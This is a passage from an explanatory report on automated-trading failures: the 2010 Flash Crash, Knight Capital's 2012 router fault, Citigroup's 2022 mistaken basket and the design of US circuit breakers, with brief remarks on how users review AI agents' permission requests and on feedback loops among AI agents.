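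The second reviewer would help more by looking at the original evidence without seeing the machine's answer. If that person catches 70% of errors, independently of the first reviewer, the two together miss 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, and the chain succeeds about 81% of the time. However, the second reviewer has to do the work from scratch, which uses up much of the time the machine saved.

### Counting approvals

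AI agents often ask a user for permission before they run a command or delete a file. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well users review these requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and users approve all the harmless ones. The approval rate would be 99% if users rejected every harmful request and 100% if they rejected none.

| User | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate |
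|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of harmful requests | 7 | 99.3% |
| Catches 30% | 3 | 99.7% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |

The approval rates of a fairly careful user and one who never reads the requests differ by less than one percentage point. A high approval rate could mean that users have stopped paying attention or that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. To find out which, a company could do what Skitka did and plant a few requests it knows are wrong, where approving them does no damage, and count how many of them users refuse.

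## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that hundreds of billions of dollars in market value disappeared and came back with no news to explain it. Trading programs at many firms reacted to one another's trades, and nobody reviewed the trades one by one, whereas in the military cases a crew or a planner had at least a formal chance to check what one system was doing.

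### The E-mini and the firms that trade it

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that pays out in cash. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed today. Each E-mini was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as protection, because the seller gains if share prices fall.

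A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small gap between the two prices. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second. Both buy from a seller who arrives now and sell to a buyer who arrives a little later, and neither wants to hold many contracts for long.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade during main trading hours from 3 to 6 May and sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. It classes only 16 as high-frequency traders, but they accounted for 34% of trading on the three days before the crash. Almost 200 market makers accounted for another 10%.

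### Minute by minute

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. The table is based on that report, with some details from Aldrich and colleagues. All times are New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
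| About 2:42 p.m. | The E-mini's price, which has been sinking all day, starts to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The E-mini has lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, and the exchange pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:49 p.m. | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sell for one cent |
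| 2:50 p.m. | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier level, and most shares trade normally |

The joint report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company had said in May that it did not intend to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, recalled in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that investors were already nervous on 6 May because of bad economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

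When the exchange paused trading, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

### How volume fed on itself

Each minute, the fund company's program aimed to sell 9% of the total number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This rule makes some sense in an ordinary market, because heavy trading usually means there are more buyers and a sale of a given size will move the price less. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can be very different from how many contracts people want to keep.

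High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. Once they held as many as they wanted, they started selling, mostly to one another. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls this "hot potato" trading and explains that it raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

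An invented example shows how the loop works. Suppose that other people trade 1,000 contracts a minute, and that buyers who intend to keep their contracts will take up to 100 a minute from the program. Each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute as fast traders pass it around.

| Minute | Program sells | Lasting buyers take | Fast traders still hold | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
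| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 171 | 100 | 71 | 2,710 |
| 3 | 244 | 100 | 215 | 3,439 |
| 4 | 310 | 100 | 424 | 4,095 |
| 5 | 369 | 100 | 693 | 4,686 |

By the fifth minute, the program is selling four times as many contracts as in the first, but buyers who plan to keep their contracts want no more than before. If the fast traders together will hold only 500 contracts, they now have to sell too, and the price must drop until someone else wants to buy.

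In the earlier feedback formula, g is 9% × 10 = 0.9, so each round returns 90% of the extra volume and the volume would level off at ten times its starting point. If each contract changed hands only once, g would be 0.09 and the program would settle at about 99 sales a minute, which the lasting buyers could absorb. If each changed hands twelve times, g would be 1.08 and the volume would keep growing until something interrupted the feedback.

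The real figures fit this pattern. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and the pause. If those were 9% of the volume, the market traded about 390,000 contracts in thirteen and a half minutes, roughly five times the average pace of the previous three days. If the market had traded at that average pace, the program would have sold about 7,000 contracts by the pause and needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell all 75,000.

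The hot-potato trading only partly explains the high volume, since trading over the whole of 6 May was more than double the usual level. But even at double the usual pace, the program would have sold only about 14,000 contracts by 2:45.

### From futures to shares

The E-mini and the shares in the S&P 500 are two ways to own much the same thing, so their prices normally stay close. Traders called arbitrageurs keep them together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If the E-mini trades at 1,090 while the shares imply 1,100, an arbitrageur who buys one contract and sells the matching shares gains ten points, or $500. The purchase pushes the futures price up and the sale pushes share prices down.

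Arbitrage between futures and shares is useful when the price difference is small, but on 6 May it also carried the selling from the futures market into the share market. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who bought most of the excess E-minis were probably doing this kind of arbitrage.

The worst prices came after the futures market had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, so falling prices led to more selling. In some shares, there were almost no buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

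Such prices were possible because some firms posted placeholder orders, known as stub quotes, at prices they never expected anyone to accept. When the genuine orders ran out, the exchanges' computers matched incoming orders with the placeholders, as their rules required. Unlike a missile launch, these trades could be reversed, and exchanges later cancelled many of them.

### The five-second pause

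CME Group's futures exchange had a circuit breaker called Stop Logic, which prevented a chain of stop-loss orders from moving the price too far at once. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points. When a larger move was about to happen, the exchange stopped matching trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then combined the waiting orders in an auction to find a new starting price, as it did every morning.

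Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. If the pause helped, it did so by letting new buy orders collect before anyone could trade against them. It also let all the waiting orders together set the price after the pause, instead of whichever stop-loss order was next in line. CME Group's chief executive, Craig Donohue, said a month later that the pause had given the market an opportunity "to source needed liquidity at a crucial time", according to a CME Group statement.

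The timing is the best evidence for this view, since the price had been falling almost in a straight line and rebounded almost immediately after the pause. But a single case can't rule out that the low price would have brought buyers back anyway.

Another explanation, from Aldrich and colleagues, is that traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the data and come back once they knew which prices were old. As the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, started to arrive late, so traders were seeing old prices without knowing it. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reporting system began to mark the trades as late, and prices recovered from then on. They call this explanation preliminary and accept that the late reports may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. The pause may also have been necessary for the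 recovery but not enough on its own.

The pause did not protect the share market. Accenture shares fell to one cent more than three minutes after E-mini trading resumed. In May 2010 CME Group recommended that the share exchanges adopt a coordinated version of the same safeguard, and later rules introduced halts for single shares.

### Whether one sale was large enough

CME Group (2010) rejected the regulators' emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

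Comparing the sale with the number of contracts that intermediaries would hold gives a better measure of its effect than either percentage. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, and the program sold nearly six times that number before the pause. The first percentage compares sales made in a few minutes with a whole day's trading. The second follows from the program's own rule, which would have kept the share near 9% however much harm the sales did. Both also count hot-potato trades as if they were real demand.

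Another figure from the study supports the regulators more directly. During the fall, investors who were building lasting positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought, almost exactly the number the program sold. Without the program, these investors' purchases and sales would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same. But some of them bought because the price had dropped, so their behavior would have changed. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators' report drew on an early version of the study, and all four of the study's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

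A stronger argument from critics is that the price rose after the pause, while the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, and the number of willing buyers at the time must have mattered too.

The data firm Nanex argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would make it hard to blame for pushing the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study that found half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

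Earlier crashes also followed large sales. Kyle and Obizhaeva list several, including one in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale quietly sold billions of euros of futures that a rogue trader had bought. A nervous market was probably not enough to cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages in similarly tense conditions. Prices followed a similar path in the same hour of the afternoon, apart from the sudden fall and rebound on 6 May. One comparison day is weak evidence, but it suggests that something more specific than stress or heavy message traffic set off the crash.

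### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by measuring, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers did the opposite. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not.

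The result suggests that the fast traders as a group neither panicked nor switched strategy. But the same strategy can do more harm in a crash than on a quiet day. High-frequency traders accounted for 55% of the most aggressive selling just before the price dropped a step, compared with 34% of such selling in general. Selling at that moment earns a small profit at the expense of slower traders when prices fall only briefly. When many sellers are competing for few buyers, it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner.

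High-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price was falling sharply. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), concluded that these traders competed with the large seller for buyers and appeared to have made the fall worse. The more cautious published version does not claim to separate cause from effect. This seems right, because a falling price leads traders to sell, and their sales lower the price further.

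The published test also has limits. It treats 16 accounts as one group, so it could miss a firm that switched off its programs if others took over the trading. The fall lasted only thirteen and a half minutes, even counted from the start of the large sale, which makes a change in behaviour hard to detect. The study covers only futures, so it cannot show whether fast traders withdrew from the share market, where the strangest prices appeared.

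### A broken link between markets

According to regulators, arbitrageurs spread the crash from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash* that the link between the markets also broke down, which made the crash worse. Normally, a large seller of E-minis can reach buyers in many markets, because arbitrageurs buy the contracts and sell shares elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, only buyers in the E-mini market are left, and the price has to fall much further to attract them.

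As evidence, an INSEAD Knowledge article on the study reports that prices of the same shares on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash.

The two accounts are compatible if arbitrage first spread the selling and then stopped. The order of events favours Menkveld and Yueshen's account but doesn't prove it, because an earlier problem could have driven away both arbitrageurs and ordinary buyers. Late price reports, for example, would have made it risky to compare prices across markets. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

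Their theory may also help explain why the program sold its last 40,000 contracts without another crash. Once arbitrage resumed, buyers in other markets could again absorb some of the selling. However, Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen found large unused arbitrage opportunities both before and after the pause, so the link between markets did not recover all at once.

### Navinder Sarao

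In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded on his own account in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. According to prosecutors, as reported in Fortune (2016), he used a modified program to place large sell orders in the E-mini. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the price dropped. He then cancelled the orders and bought at the lower price. The prosecutors said this contributed to the instability that led to the crash.

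Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to pay the $12.9 million he had earned from illegal trading. The original 22 charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats.

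Sarao's guilty plea is good evidence that he placed fake orders, but little evidence of how they affected the market on 6 May, because he was in no special position to know that. The CFTC found that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, and had tried tens of thousands of times. Only one of those days had a crash like this, so his orders could have been dangerous only in combination with something much rarer.

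Aldrich and colleagues checked the mechanism directly and found that sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied, but only at prices far from the current one. In their data, such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and could not have foreseen it. An expert for the government had concluded the opposite about distant orders. Aldrich and colleagues admit they can't rule out that some firm's program was monitoring those orders and withdrew because of them.

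The regulators' account, in which a large sale responded to trading volume it had helped create, therefore explains more than the alternatives do. The breakdown in arbitrage may explain why prices fell so far. Sarao's orders may have added slightly to the selling pressure, but there is no good evidence that the market would have avoided the crash without them.

### Programs that worked as designed

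None of these accounts requires a malfunction in a trading program. The sell program followed its 9% rule, the fast traders' programs kept their holdings small, the arbitrageurs' programs compared prices, and the exchanges matched orders with the best price available, even when that was one cent. Each step may have had an error rate of zero, in the narrow sense used earlier, but the loss came from how the programs reacted to one another.

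The decision to sell without a price limit was the closest thing to a first error. A simple condition, such as stopping if the price fell 2% in five minutes, would probably have halted the program before 2:45. A trader watching the screen could also have halted it by hand, with about three and a half minutes to act after the steep fall began. The crews of the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg had less time.

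Ordinary testing might not have revealed the danger. Run on a recording of an earlier day, the program would have sold at a steady pace, because recorded volume does not rise when the program sells. To find the loop, a tester needs a simulation in which other traders react. Aldrich and colleagues built one, and in their model the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up existing orders to slower investors who trade on what they think a share is worth. If that is right, a change in the mix of traders can make a market more fragile even if every program stays the same.

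### How far the likeness to AI goes

AI agents trading with one another could form similar loops. IT Brew (2025) gives the example of retailers whose AI agents follow a rule to order twelve months of stock from China and look for the cheapest vendor. If many of them acted on the same tariff news, demand and prices would surge, with no circuit breakers in these marketplaces to stop them. Each order would look reasonable to the retailer that placed it. If the agents also took rising prices as a sign of scarcity and ordered more, they would repeat the sell program's mistake of reading their own effect on the market as information about it.

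The comparison with language models is weaker in other ways. The sell program could respond only to volume. A language model given the same task could also read the price and the news, and might notice that something was wrong and stop. It might equally find a convincing reason to continue, and no one-line rule would predict which. Outside analysts had trouble reconstructing the 2010 crash because they could not see the programs' code, but even the code would not be enough to predict a language model's actions.

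High-frequency traders respond in milliseconds, while a language model often needs seconds for a single step and a shipment from China takes weeks. A retailer has much more time to cancel a mistaken order than the fund company had to stop its program, but the extra time helps only if somebody is watching total demand and not just their own orders.

In markets, every trade also produces a price that a circuit breaker can monitor. An agent that edits software or answers customers has no comparable number that drops by 5% when things go wrong. The Flash Crash ended quickly because many investors had their own estimates of the shares' value and bought when prices fell far below them. A group of AI agents that all rely on the same data or model may have no member that judges independently and can correct the error.

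## Two trading-firm errors: Knight Capital 2012 and Citigroup 2022

The losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 each began with a mistake inside the firm, which the firm could have caught before any order reached an exchange. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, each firm's programs largely worked as designed. No automatic control stopped Knight's faulty orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Citigroup's systems blocked more than half of a mistaken order and later suspended most of the rest, and the bank lost $48 million.

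### The old code on Knight's eighth server

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. A router like this has to count the shares it has traded so that it stops when the parent order is complete. The count works as a corrective feedback loop, because each purchase reduces the amount left to buy.

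*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that fined the firm $12 million, traces the failure back nine years. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if it was switched on.

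In July 2012, Knight updated the router to handle a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. This would have been safe if Knight had removed the old code, as it intended. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. As a result, the same flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

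The programme began on 1 August. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders went through the old code and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight's loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, it would have lost about $5 million while someone took thirty seconds to understand the problem. The average is only a rough guide because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

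The firm had much more time before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for early trading, separate from the 212, triggered these emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had understood the first email, the firm would have had 89 minutes to fix the server before the market opened.

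When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Several sources fed this account, so staff could not quickly tell which one was responsible. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

In one attempted fix, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common response to problems after a software change, but it is safe only if the old version can handle the current inputs. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which now activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

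By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. A market-wide halt would probably have been little help, because it is triggered by a falling index and Knight was buying some stocks while selling others.

The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in under a second. If the router had stopped there and the loss had been proportional to the size of the positions, the mistake would have cost about $140,000.

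### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. At more than $7,600 a unit, that created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes the error in its *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the bank's London trading company.

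The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at relied on an outside price feed that was unavailable, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not use them. The check failed because the displayed total was just the number the trader had entered, with a minus sign. An error message would have been safer, and a price from another source even safer. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends choosing backup data in advance for this situation in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

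At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large banks and investment firms, says that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 were soft blocks, which a trader can. Reading all the warnings would have taken 40 screens, but the trader could override every soft block with one click, and did.

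One soft block applied to any basket worth over $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, did not show the basket's value. A final box then showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked outright by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
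| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which helps explain why, in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, it sold less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales, but the timing makes a connection likely.

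Two teams should have noticed the error. The one that usually watched the algorithm's orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other desks to find out who or what had caused the fall. The second team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

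The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk screen showed a large and rapidly growing position in the opposite direction to what the trader expected. Cancelling took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30.

### Hard limits, warnings and monitors

Both firms had all three kinds of protection in some form.

| | Knight | Citigroup |
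|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | $2 million position limit, not connected to the router | $2 billion per stock order, but none for the whole basket |
| Warning | 97 emails that staff generally did not read | 646 soft warnings that one click could override |
| Monitor | A screen without automatic alerts or the limits themselves | Alerts that one desk did not escalate and another team's software mostly hid |
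| Time until trading stopped | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Average loss per minute | $10.2 million | $3.5 million |

A hard limit works even if nobody is paying attention. A warning depends on someone reading it, and at Citigroup that was the person who had made the mistake and still believed the basket was worth $58 million. Monitoring requires someone who is watching, understands what they see and can stop the orders, and trading has usually begun by then.

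At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The 646 soft warnings and the two monitoring teams stopped none of it. This comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of warnings, because regulators do not publish notices about mistakes that a trader caught in time. But it shows that even many warnings give little protection when a trader can dismiss them all with one click.

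Soft warnings can work better if someone other than the trader has to handle them. FINRA describes firms that give staff written steps for reviewing a stopped order, require them to record why they released it, and have a supervisor check those reasons afterwards. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Later that year, after a smaller incident, a trader said the pop-up often appeared because of data problems. Like the reviewers in the experiments on machine advice, traders who see mostly harmless warnings have little reason to read each one.

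### How firms set the limits

The usual objection to hard limits is that they also block legitimate trades. Several firms raised it while the SEC was preparing the rule on such limits that it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). One warned that a filter for duplicate orders would reject genuine ones that happened to look alike. Others objected to counting every order towards a credit limit, because some strategies place many orders and complete only a few.

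The SEC replied that brokers should base their limits on each customer's business, finances and trading history. Brokers may also discount open orders according to how likely the orders are to trade. If a customer normally completes 5% of its orders, counting all of them in full would overstate its likely purchases twentyfold. A broker that discounts orders has to keep checking that its estimate is accurate.

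Citigroup's hard limit for each stock was $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average of about $166,000 per stock in the basket the trader intended. The limit was so high that a basket more than 7,600 times the intended size could still pass, because its average order was only about $1.3 billion.

After the incident, the bank cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and added a hard limit of $4 billion for a whole basket. Its New York desk had had a whole-basket limit since 2013. The FCA concluded that this control would have cancelled the entire order. A $4 billion limit is also 69 times the size of the basket the trader wanted, so it would rarely get in the way of ordinary business. But it does not catch smaller slips:

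| Basket entered | $100 million soft limit | $4 billion hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| $58 million, as intended | Passes | Passes |
| $580 million, one extra zero | Warning | Passes |
| $5.8 billion, two extra zeros | Warning | Blocked |
| $444 billion, wrong box | Warning | Blocked |

Lowering the hard limit would catch the extra zero but block more genuine trades. It is better to compare each order with the stock's usual trading volume, because an order that is routine for a large company's stock may be far too large for a small company's. Citigroup already blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only if they bypassed its algorithms. The FCA found that the same limit would have stopped every order in the mistaken basket.

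A wrongly blocked trade is usually less harmful than a wrongly blocked missile launch, since a second person can approve the trade a few minutes later. If prices move 0.5% against the bank during the wait, it still loses $290,000 on a $58 million basket, or $25 million on a genuine $5 billion one. Prices are about as likely to move in the bank's favour, so the average cost is small, but a trader with a large unprotected position has good reason to dislike the delay.

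Firms therefore need a way to raise a limit, but this can weaken the protection over time. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allow a broker to change a limit after it has blocked an order, if the change is appropriate and the broker records its reasons. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for over two years. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders.

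The PRA describes a more widespread problem in another Citigroup system, where traders changed a maximum-size limit about 985 times in 14 months without knowing that they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most did not loosen the control, but a limit that traders can change by themselves gives little more protection than a soft warning. A temporary increase is safer if another person has to approve it and the software later restores the old value.

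### Why the US rule did not protect Knight

The SEC's 2010 rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and those that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. To show why checking afterwards is too slow, the SEC described a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. SEC staff later explained that sending an order and then quickly cancelling it does not satisfy the rule, because the order might trade first.

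The rule began to take effect in July 2011 and applied in full by the end of November, eight months before Knight's loss. Knight had several controls against mistaken orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router. They could check the 212 parent orders, which were normal, but not the millions of child orders the router then created. A price control carried over to child orders, but it did not cover parent orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

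A check can only catch errors made before it runs, so the last automatic check needs to come just before the irreversible action. At Knight, a simple comparison of the shares customers had ordered with the shares the router was trying to trade would have exposed the fault.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive then signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, but because of a drafting error, the certificate lacked the statement that the firm complied.

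Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to generate live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC's argument that its rule would have worked if Knight had followed it is convincing, because a working link between the $2 million limit and the router would have stopped the orders almost immediately. However, the SEC had an interest in showing this, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight could probably have built the link, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. The rule's weakness was that it left each firm to judge whether its own controls were "reasonably designed". That flexibility lets brokers avoid blocking legitimate trades, but it also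 allowed Knight to overlook its router until the router failed.

Citigroup had a similar failure in May 2021, a year before the $444 billion basket. Staff had asked for some of its router's checks to be switched off because an earlier system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's control against duplicate orders. The router later generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before the bank did. The PRA found that Citigroup tested each system separately but did not test the flow of orders through all of them, so a gap between two systems could easily go unnoticed.

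Regulators still find many of these weaknesses. In December 2025, FINRA reported that some brokers set limits at unreasonable levels, left certain types of order out of their checks, or had no adequate procedure for restoring limits after a temporary increase. In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. Its findings included unclear responsibility for trading controls and inconsistent records of testing, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

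## Stock-market circuit breakers

Citigroup's internal limits could stop only its own orders. In the Flash Crash, the damage came from many firms reacting to one another, so a remedy had to stop all of them at once. A stock-market circuit breaker does this by automatically halting or limiting trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced their first in 1988, after the Dow Jones average fell more than 20% in one day in October 1987, Vereckey writes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that regulators wanted to "let everybody take a deep breath and gather some information".

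### Four design choices

The designer of a circuit breaker has to choose what triggers it, what it stops, how long the halt lasts and how trading restarts. The main US rules set these differently for the whole market and for single shares.

| | Whole market | One share, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | One share, 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | The best offer or bid stays at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | The exchange decides |
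| What stops | All shares and related derivatives | Trades outside the band, then all trading in the share | Trades outside the band, then all trading in the share if the exchange calls a halt |
| Duration | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%, the rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes | The rest of the night |
| Restart | Auctions, or the next trading day | Auction on the share's main exchange | A later session |

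The 7% and 13% halts apply only until 3:25 p.m., because a later halt would run into the market close. In March 2020, the futures exchange in Chicago had matching limits for stock-index futures and an overnight limit of 5% in either direction, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy.

The rules for single shares, called limit up-limit down, replaced a simpler trial scheme that followed the Flash Crash. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how they work. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band usually extends 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for the rest. If a large company's share has averaged $25, it can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer drops to $23.75, a 15-second wait begins. If no buyer accepts the offer and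 the seller doesn't withdraw it in that time, trading stops for five minutes.

The wait prevents many halts. In 2025, shares reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, but only 10,763 (11%) of these led to a pause. That is about 43 pauses a day across the market, mostly in smaller companies. The number rose 22% from 2024, but the committee saw no need to adjust the bands.

Because the band follows recent prices, it catches sudden moves but can miss slower ones. Suppose a large company's share falls steadily by 6% every five minutes. Its five-minute average is then only about 3% above the latest price, so the share never reaches the edge of its band, even though it loses about 31% in half an hour. The market-wide breaker measures from the previous close, which stays fixed, so it would catch a fall like this in the index. Using both covers more kinds of trouble, but they can still miss a slow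 collapse in a single share.

The single-share rules did not change in substance in 2025. The main change of 2026 came because several exchanges planned to start overnight trading on 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets overnight price bands that stay fixed until morning. The lower edge is 20% below either the closing price or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper edge is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closes at $50 and last sells for $45 before 7:45 p.m. can therefore trade between $36 and $60 overnight.

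Trading in a share does not pause automatically when its price reaches an overnight band. The exchange may halt trading, but the halt then lasts all night. This makes sense if few people are trading, because a five-minute pause helps only if new buyers arrive within five minutes. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The exchanges call the overnight rules a first phase and plan to collect data before proposing permanent ones.

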